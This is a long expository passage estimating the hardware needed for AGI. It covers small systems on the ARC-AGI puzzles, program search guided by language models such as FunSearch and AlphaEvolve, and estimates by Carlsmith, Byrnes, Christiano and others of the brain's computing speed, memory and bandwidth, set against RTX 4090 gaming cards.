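More recent work on small machines has focused on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, contains only puzzles that at least two ordinary people solved.

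CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the closest of the neural systems to Solomonoff's ideal. For each puzzle, it trains a new, randomly initialized network of only 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) to describe that puzzle in as few bits as possible. This resembles the preference for short programs in Levin search, but CompressARC adjusts the network gradually instead of trying one program after another. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a gaming card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It learns nothing from any other puzzle, so the 20 minutes includes all of its training.

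The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. It starts with a guess at the answer, then goes through up to 16 rounds of updating its working state several times and revising the guess. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 after about three days of training on four Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which was more computation than the annual ARC Prize contest allowed. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, stayed within the limit by training a model on public puzzles beforehand and only adjusting it during the contest.

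TRM, a tiny network, has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can answer, because it relies on a label that identifies each puzzle. It solved no puzzles when the label was blank or random. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) also attributes about 11 percentage points of TRM's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 to a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle.

Others have since improved on TRM. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for a simplified version. It also cites 53.8% and 16.0% for URM, a related model with twice as many network blocks that trained for twice as many passes through the data. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that reached about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Training it from scratch and producing its answers took just over four hours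 on one H100, roughly one-seventieth of TRM's chip time. Cognizant's researchers had first wanted to guide an evolutionary search, but the network that supplied candidate answers worked better than the search.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 system that still uses explicit program search and has no neural network. It evolves programs that compress each puzzle's examples, and uses built-in pattern detectors to choose which programs to try. AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, at 30 processor-seconds and $0.000035 per puzzle. Its designers supplied the pattern detectors, so its efficiency depends partly on human knowledge of the puzzles.

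### Contests with fixed hardware

The ARC Prize contest tests what modest hardware can do on puzzles entrants have not seen. Entries run without internet access and within a fixed computing limit, which in 2025 was twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards. Together, the four cards are about one and a half times as fast as an RTX 4090 at ordinary arithmetic. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.20 each.

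The budget covers only the contest run. According to NVIDIA, NVARC started from an existing 4-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on material for this task. The team also generated large amounts of artificial puzzle data in advance. The result is good evidence that modest hardware can run such a system and adapt it to new puzzles, but not that the same hardware could have trained it from scratch.

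Large models were not far ahead when the 2025 contest ended. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.81 per puzzle. The gap grew much wider in 2026. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model scored above 90% on both versions of the benchmark, at a negligible cost per puzzle, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hardware or cost |
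|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070 |
| TRM | 45% | 8% | About three days of training on four H100s |
| Cognizant's model | 76% | 17% | Just over four hours on one H100, including training |
| AlexNot | – | 13% | 30 processor-seconds per puzzle |
| NVARC | – | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle, excluding earlier training |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% | $0.81 per puzzle, excluding training |
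| GPT-5.6 | Over 90% | Over 90% | Negligible per puzzle, excluding training |

The scores are not strictly comparable. The first four systems answered public puzzles, which their designers could study, while NVARC's score is for the private set. Commercial models answer a third, semi-private set, because running them means sending the puzzles to the companies. Chollet and colleagues suspect that large models have trained on ARC material, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour names in its reasoning when the prompt contained only numbers. They cannot say how much such training helps. Most of the small systems also trained on ARC puzzles.

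None of this is likely to explain the whole difference between 24% and more than 90%. Small networks have come much closer to large models on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are more complex. TRM and Cognizant's model can solve only grid puzzles, while GPT-5.6 also writes software and answers questions. The small systems therefore support only the claim that good design can greatly reduce the computation needed to train a system for one kind of problem.

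The 2026 contest may narrow the gap. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's earlier entry and reached 31.53% on the public leaderboard, within the contest's hardware limits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offers a bonus for the first eligible entry to reach 85%. Submissions were due on November 2, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for December 4, 2026.

### Search guided by language models

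A language model trained on a large amount of code can provide the guiding distribution that Levin search needs. It assigns high probability to the kinds of program that people write, so it may propose a long but sensible program after relatively few attempts. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, keeps a stock of programs and gives a few of the best to a language model, which writes a new one. An ordinary processor runs and scores the new program, and good programs join the stock. The search is incremental because each proposal can build on earlier successes.

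In one experiment, FunSearch looked for large sets of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496. Such a search tries on the order of a million programs, or about 2²⁰. A blind search of that size would cover only programs up to about 20 bits long, and the functions FunSearch wrote are much longer.

The search itself is fairly cheap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran FunSearch with StarCoder, an openly available model with about 15 billion parameters. A run used 15 data-centre graphics processors for two days, or 720 processor-hours, and cost an estimated $800 to $1,400. Training StarCoder took about 320,000 processor-hours on 512 similar processors, more than 400 times as much processor time as one search.

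Training StarCoder took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment it trained on. At peak speed, a thousand RTX 4090s would need about 13 days to do this, and a single card would need about 35 years. A large commodity cluster could therefore train a guide of this size if its network were fast enough to keep the cards busy. But StarCoder is far less capable than current models and is not close to AGI.

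A program search needs fewer attempts when a better model guides it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini models and can improve whole programs instead of single functions. Its developers say that it needs only thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. The roughly thousandfold reduction in proposals, equivalent to about ten bits, comes from using much larger models, and Google has not published how much computing it used to train them.

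Similar methods work on ARC. Chollet and colleagues describe a system by Eric Pang that writes Python programs for each puzzle and builds a library of reusable parts, much as DreamCoder does. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, also trains its language model on its own attempts, so the model gets better at guiding the search. It solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. This method could move some of the training onto smaller machines, but SOAR starts from models that have already been trained extensively.

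Guided search can also be expensive. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. This raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Guided search also needs an automatic way to check each attempt. FunSearch can run and score a program in moments, but much human work, such as judging a business plan, has no comparable test.

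By 2026, modest hardware could run fairly capable guides. ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar video games without instructions. The Duck, an agent by Tufa Labs, won first place at the contest's first milestone (ARC Prize, 2026). It uses an open model with 27 billion parameters to write and run Python code as it plays. The model runs locally at about one byte per parameter, so its weights need about 27 gigabytes, slightly more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made the agent worse, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the game. The model's ability to process images also came from its original training.

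For comparison with a large model, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games, at a total cost of $26,000. That is too expensive for most hobbyists but tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

These systems support the claim about running. Once someone has trained a good guide, a small group can download it and use it to find new programs on a few graphics cards. The systems also give some support to the claim about discovery, because the search may find better algorithms for AI itself. They do not show that the group could have trained the guide on those cards. FunSearch with StarCoder comes closest, but its guide would take a thousand gaming cards at least two weeks to train, and later systems used models with much more training.

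## Estimates of the brain's processing speed

None of these small systems can do anything like the full range of human intellectual work. The human brain is the only system known to do it, so researchers often estimate running compute by working out how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. They take the result as roughly enough for AGI.

The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. Studying the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough, but not that so much is necessary. Carlsmith likens the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

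The brain's way of working is far from the most computationally efficient way to play chess. Byrnes guesses in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play better than any person. A honey bee's brain, by comparison, has about a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubts that the saving would be as large across everything people do. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he argues that at least one of these many tasks probably uses much of the brain's capacity and is done by a method within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible. A machine that matched people at everything would have to match them at that task too.

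### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain in just enough detail to reproduce what it does. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to its synapses. Each spike slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron, which fires if its voltage gets high enough. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

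The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive per second in total. In the simplest model, each spike takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, partly because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds. The resulting estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An RTX 4090, which peaks at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could supply the low figure with about an eighth of its capacity. The high figure would take about 1,200 cards.

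Many older estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second, which would raise the total at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith prefers the lower rates mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated that the actual average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 0.16.

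A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, but a simulation may have to check each neuron far more often than a spike reaches a given synapse. One simple operation every ten milliseconds requires 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, requires about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, these figures again give about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

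He expects learning to fit within the same range. The standard way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation they need, and many of the changes that learning makes in the brain are slow. He also doubts that the brain's other signals add much. Chemicals that spread between cells act slowly and on whole groups of neurons. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

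All of this assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a simulation instead updated every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Most of those updates would change nothing, because spikes are so rare, but graphics cards are bad at skipping them. The commenter on Byrnes's essay who objected that the brain's signalling is too sparse for such cards accepts about 10¹⁴ signals per second, but still thinks a brain model would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on them, because it would have to include ten times as many synapses, most of them zeros, and update them all 100 times a second. The difference between needing one gaming card and needing 1,200 could therefore come entirely from how the cards work, even if the estimates agreed about the brain.

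### Comparing brain regions with artificial systems

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up from there. Moravec based his figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of seeing. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second, and multiplied by about 100,000 for the whole brain.

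*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his findings, lists several retinal functions that Moravec left out, including anticipating motion, adapting to changes in light and signalling when something expected fails to appear. The multiplier also ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's starting point therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

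Estimates based on deep neural networks that predict the retina's output spikes are much higher. Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that modelling a whole retina this way would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Estimates of the brain's needs based on the retina thus differ by up to a factor of 100 million. The networks predict responses to natural images better than various other models do, but they may use far more computation than necessary. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a much simpler model whose predictions had an 80% correlation with a retinal cell's response to natural film. The cell's own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with one another.

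Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, which handles later stages of seeing. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, and the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. Carlsmith then assumes that the visual cortex uses a hundredth of its capacity on this task, and that fully human performance would take a hundred times the network's computation. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More extreme assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his figures for the hundredth and the hundredfold increase "very made-up", so the method only suggests that the count of spikes is not far too low.

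Eric Drexler, an engineer, made similar comparisons in 2019 with networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. By these comparisons, a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, and he concluded that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. His method has the same weakness as Carlsmith's visual estimate. The visual cortex also takes part in prediction, movement and learning, and image networks make mistakes that no person would. If a network does only a small part of a region's work, scaling up its computing power to the whole brain will give too low an estimate.

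### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at body temperature. If one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about eight bits, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The same computer with the multiplying circuits that engineers actually build could perform only about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

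In theory, a system can carry out complicated computations while erasing almost nothing, so this is not a strict ceiling on what the brain does. Christiano accepts the theory but would be extremely surprised if the brain worked that way. He would readily bet that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, for the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most 10²⁰ of these molecules per second, so Christiano is very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough.

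The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects evolution to have brought the brain within a factor of a hundred or so of this limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which would mean that the brain computes an enormous amount. Byrnes replies that neurons spend much of their energy on moving signals, which takes no computation. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the limit, and he doubts that the brain does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work with each spike.

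Carlsmith's fourth method starts from how much information the brain can move. Christiano estimates that if a neuron spikes about once a second, and the timing is accurate to a millisecond, each spike carries about 10 bits, because it could have come in any of a thousand milliseconds. From the number and length of the brain's fibres, he estimates that the brain moves about 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances and 10¹¹ among nearby neurons. The V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, exchanges data with its own memory about 10 times as fast as the brain moves it among nearby neurons, and with other chips about 300 times as fast as the brain moves it over long distances. Christiano argues that, without other evidence, we should guess that the brain's computing speed is also no higher than the V100's, which is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

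The weak point of Christiano's estimate is the ratio of communication to computation, which human designers have changed over time. Older processors did less computing for each byte they moved, so using their ratio would put the brain even lower than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, used the ratio from eight supercomputers. It estimated that the brain sends 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals per second along its connections, and found that the supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each comparable step. This gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at least a hundred times Christiano's figure.

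### The overall estimate and its rivals

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 12 RTX 4090s, is more likely than not enough to match the brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 12 million cards. These estimates leave room for a substantial chance that a dozen cards are far too few. He also warns that the experts he interviewed probably leaned towards low estimates, and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

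Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reached much higher figures in 2008, but they were estimating what it would take to emulate a brain, which means copying a particular one closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. Their figure depends on the level of detail. A model in which every neuron sends spikes needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the electrical activity within each cell needs 10²², and tracking single molecules needs 10⁴³. At a workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to think the necessary level of detail would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. An AGI does not have to copy a particular brain, so it could run on much less computing power.

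Much of the gap at the low end comes from updating everything at each time step. Carlsmith notes that 10¹⁸ doesn't match the method Sandberg and Bostrom used elsewhere. With 10¹⁵ elements, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, that method would give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Counting only arriving spikes, at 10 FLOP each, would give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s at peak |
|---|---|---|
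| Christiano, from communication | 10¹⁴ or less | about 1 or fewer |
| Moravec, from the retina | about 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Drexler, from neural networks | 10¹⁵ or less | 12 or fewer |
| Carlsmith, from counting spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.1 to 1,200 |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 120 to 3,600 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, for emulation | 10¹⁸ to 10²² | 12,000 to 120 million |

### Running the brain's algorithm without its neurons

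Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count and lowers it. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher figure seems to come from rounding up and from assuming all neurons are as well connected as those in the cortex. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, which gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Byrnes mainly argues that a computer would not have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far longer. Someone who understood the brain's learning algorithm could likewise write it directly for a silicon chip. Byrnes compares this with programs that let a PC run games for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console with a 3 megahertz processor. PCs of the 1990s ran good imitations at 25 megahertz, but one programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it in real time at 3 gigahertz,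 120 times the clock speed, although players would regard the game as the same.

Byrnes would divide the requirement by perhaps 100 to account for this, though he says he gives no justification for the number. That would lower it to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, which an ordinary desktop processor can reach. He keeps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as his upper bound.

He also compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that tenth would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought, about ten times as much as one forward and backward pass through GPT-3. If the thought and the pass do a similar amount of useful work, the brain is not especially efficient, but that is a large assumption because nobody has a common measure for the two.

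The argument about algorithms is persuasive when someone understands how the system works. The programmers who emulated the Super Nintendo knew what its processor did, but nobody knows this about the brain. Byrnes's own main doubt is that AI researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and will compensate with larger machines. His low estimate of the compute needed to run a general intelligence therefore depends on finding any such principle, which may itself take a lot of computing.

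### How much a single neuron computes

The best argument for a much higher figure is that one neuron may do far more than add up its inputs. Neurons receive most of their signals on branches called dendrites, which can produce their own spikes. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. They needed a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels per layer.

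Carlsmith calculated how much computation this network needs. The first layer takes 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps for each of its 128 channels, which requires 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add 3.4 million, for a total of roughly 10 million per millisecond. With an addition for each multiplication, this comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which would take about 24 million gaming cards. Most of the difficulty in matching the cell model came from one type of receptor on the dendrites. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed its effect from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

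The figure is an upper bound, because a smaller network might make the same predictions. Aaron Spieler and colleagues found one in 2023. Their *Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, whose structure imitates dendrites and slowly fading memory, matched the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 parameters. At two FLOP per parameter each millisecond, it would need about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier estimate. The cortex's roughly 20 billion neurons would then need 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is still four times the top of Carlsmith's range and would take about 5,000 gaming cards.

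Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy before he co-founded Anthropic, offered a general reason to expect that modeling dendrites adds little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and make their own decision first, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more such decisions than inputs, so with these figures the total can grow at most elevenfold. But this comparison assumes that the model processes every input at every time step. If a model processes inputs only when spikes arrive but still has to update 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, Carlsmith finds that the computation could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

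It is also unclear how much of a neuron's output matters. Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict individual spikes. In a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's firing within half a second. But real brains keep working despite constant noise, so they presumably don't depend on every spike being exactly right. Some neurons are very precise, however. Those that help an owl locate sounds respond to differences in timing of less than ten millionths of a second.

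Predicting a system's behaviour can also take more computation than the system itself performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which researchers would try to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates, but Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

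### What brain simulations can check

Researchers could test how much detail matters by simulating a nervous system and checking whether the simulation behaves like the animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986. Even at Beniaguev's estimate of the computing power per neuron, simulating all 302 would take 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 7% of the capacity of one RTX 4090. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. The researchers had more than enough computing power but didn't know enough about how the neurons work.

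Work on the fruit fly has got further. Philip Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had simulated the fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses, from a map of its wiring. Their very simple model of a neuron only adds up inputs, leaks charge and fires. The simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes such as sugar and which of those neurons the fly needs in order to start feeding. At 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, the highest figure Carlsmith cites for models of this kind, simulating the neurons takes about 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, less than 1% of what a desktop processor can do. This is good evidence that simple neuron models can capture how some circuits work, but weaker evidence about flexible behaviour, because the simulated brain did not learn and had no body to control.

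In 2025, Rin Kuriyama and colleagues ran the largest detailed brain simulation so far, of a whole mouse cortex with roughly 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They modelled the electrical activity along each neuron's branches. They used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the simulation ran about thirty times slower than a living brain. If it used the whole machine at peak speed, running it in real time would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹² per neuron. A human cortex at the same level of detail would need around 2 × 10²², close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for this type of model. Real programs rarely reach peak speed, so the true number of operations is probably lower.

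The mouse simulation confirms that copying neurons in such detail is far beyond any commodity cluster. But the simulated cortex does nothing that a mouse does, so researchers can learn from it only how much computing power that level of detail takes on that machine, not whether intelligence needs the detail. Nor can they conclude that the model is too simple, since a wrong connection strength or a missing body could also explain the lack of behaviour. A simulation that behaved like the animal would be much more useful. The computing power it used would be an upper bound on what the behaviour requires, and researchers could then simplify the model step by step until it stopped behaving like the animal.

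Researchers have come closest to reproducing the behavior of real neural circuits in very small ones. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move its muscles, and models at the Hodgkin-Huxley level of detail reproduce these rhythms well. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, notes that most models still cannot switch smoothly between rhythms as the animal does.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, treats recording a brain's activity and mapping its structure as requirements separate from running the model. Even complete recordings might not reveal the algorithm that Byrnes hopes to run directly. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, the processor of several early home computers. They could observe and change every transistor, but the methods did not give them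 a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

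## Memory, bandwidth and networks between machines

An AGI's knowledge must fit in memory, the processor must fetch it quickly enough, and machines that share the work must exchange their results. A computer with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Byrnes considers more than enough for AGI, could therefore still be too slow if its processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

### How much memory an adult's knowledge needs

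In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates the brain's memory by comparing it with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 would fit into about 100 GB with little loss, and that it holds 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, celebrity gossip, insects and the other things it covers. A person would need about 1 GB for such knowledge. Byrnes thinks it occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB, though Byrnes considers that rate rather high.

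10 GB spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes finds this plausible because synapses also do the brain's calculations. If a thousand different calculations need the same bit of information, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it. For example, the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the field of view, whereas an artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

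An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and can read from it at 1,000 GB per second, so it could hold 10 GB of knowledge and read all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. People also seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. Someone may look at a painting and not notice that it resembles a drawing from their childhood until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched its whole memory several times a second, nobody would need such reminders.

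In 2024 Byrnes loosened the estimate to 100 GB or less, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. As compressed text they might take up only 3 GB, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. An RTX 4090 has enough bandwidth to read 100 GB ten times a second, but not enough memory to hold it. Five cards have 120 GB between them and, reading in parallel, could read 100 GB about 50 times a second.

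A single card could instead hold the knowledge in current use and leave the other 76 GB in the PC's main memory. Reading all of that would take about 0.8 seconds at 10¹¹ bytes per second, so this would work only if most knowledge is unused most of the time.

Byrnes kept his 75% odds that one 2023 gaming PC is enough, because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But his evidence on memory is weak. One commenter objected that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes a language model from 2022 already stores everything human-level language ability requires, which is the hardest part of the question. Peek's feats don't settle it either, since they give only a lower bound on how much a brain can hold.

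Byrnes also says he had confused the information a brain has stored with its capacity to store more. He now suspects a learner needs a lot of spare capacity to keep track of countless tentative ideas, nearly all false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why researchers get better results from training a large network and then compressing it than from training a small one. It would also mean training could take much more memory than running the trained system. An AGI that keeps learning would need some of the spare capacity too, but Byrnes guesses this capacity matters for fewer than 1% of the signals between neurons.

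Byrnes worries mainly that researchers will miss one of the brain's shortcuts. He also lists unknown unknowns and the possibility that he is confused about memory and should have counted synapses. If so, an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes, which would fill between 400 and 4,000 RTX 4090s.

### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell thinks the number of synapses does matter. He is the commenter who estimated that a brain model would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on graphics cards because the brain's signalling is so sparse.

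He adds that the cards could not reach their peak speed anyway. To stay busy, an RTX 4090 must do about 83 operations for each byte it fetches from memory. It can do this when it handles many inputs at once, because it fetches each connection strength once and applies it to all of them. A single mind that thinks one thought after another does not supply many inputs at once. Cannell reckons that each operation would then need about one byte from memory, so 10¹⁴ operations per second would require 10¹⁴ bytes per second, the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. Their processors would be idle about 99% of the time.

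Byrnes replies that the brain's knowledge would fit into far fewer bytes. Cannell agrees that it could, but says that compact storage requires extra computation. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but a computer must run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large table takes much more space, but the computer can look up the point in a few steps. Cannell believes that the brain stores language in a large, sparse form and that language models store it in a compact, dense one. He estimates that training an AGI would require about 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory rather than FLOP/s.

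Another commenter reached a similar number by allowing one byte for each of 68 trillion connections. By this count, 48 data-centre cards would be fast enough to run a brain model but would have only about 5% of the memory it needs.

Byrnes doubts that the brain's extra synapses save computation. If they did, the brain should need fewer operations per thought than GPT-3, but he estimates that it needs ten times as many. Cannell replies that the two are about equal within the uncertainty, and that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. He argues that a larger network can learn as much from less data. This suits the brain, he says, because synapses take few of the brain's resources and its learning time is short, while AI companies have plenty of text and little memory. Byrnes calls a version of this argument coherent but mostly wrong, because he thinks people learn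 quickly for other reasons, such as different built-in biases.

Cannell is right about how graphics cards work. The disagreement is about how many bytes an AGI must move for each second of thought, which nobody can measure until an AGI exists. If he is also right about that, running an AGI would take a cluster of about a hundred gaming cards instead of one PC. That cluster could run dozens of copies of the same mind almost as fast as one, because the cards could fetch each connection strength once and use it for every copy.

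### The price of communication

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* uses a different measure, traversed edges per second, which counts how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. Its target is AI Impacts' estimate that the brain sends 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals per second. In 2015, hardware that could follow a billion links per second cost about $11,000, so a machine that communicated as much as a brain would have cost between $200 million and $7 billion.

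This is far more than most estimates based on FLOP/s suggest. At AI Impacts' 2015 price for computing power, the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough would have cost about $3 million. But AI Impacts' range for the brain runs from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and computing hardware for the top of that range would have cost far more than the communication hardware. Storage would have added little, since 10 to 100 terabytes of disk space cost at most $3,000.

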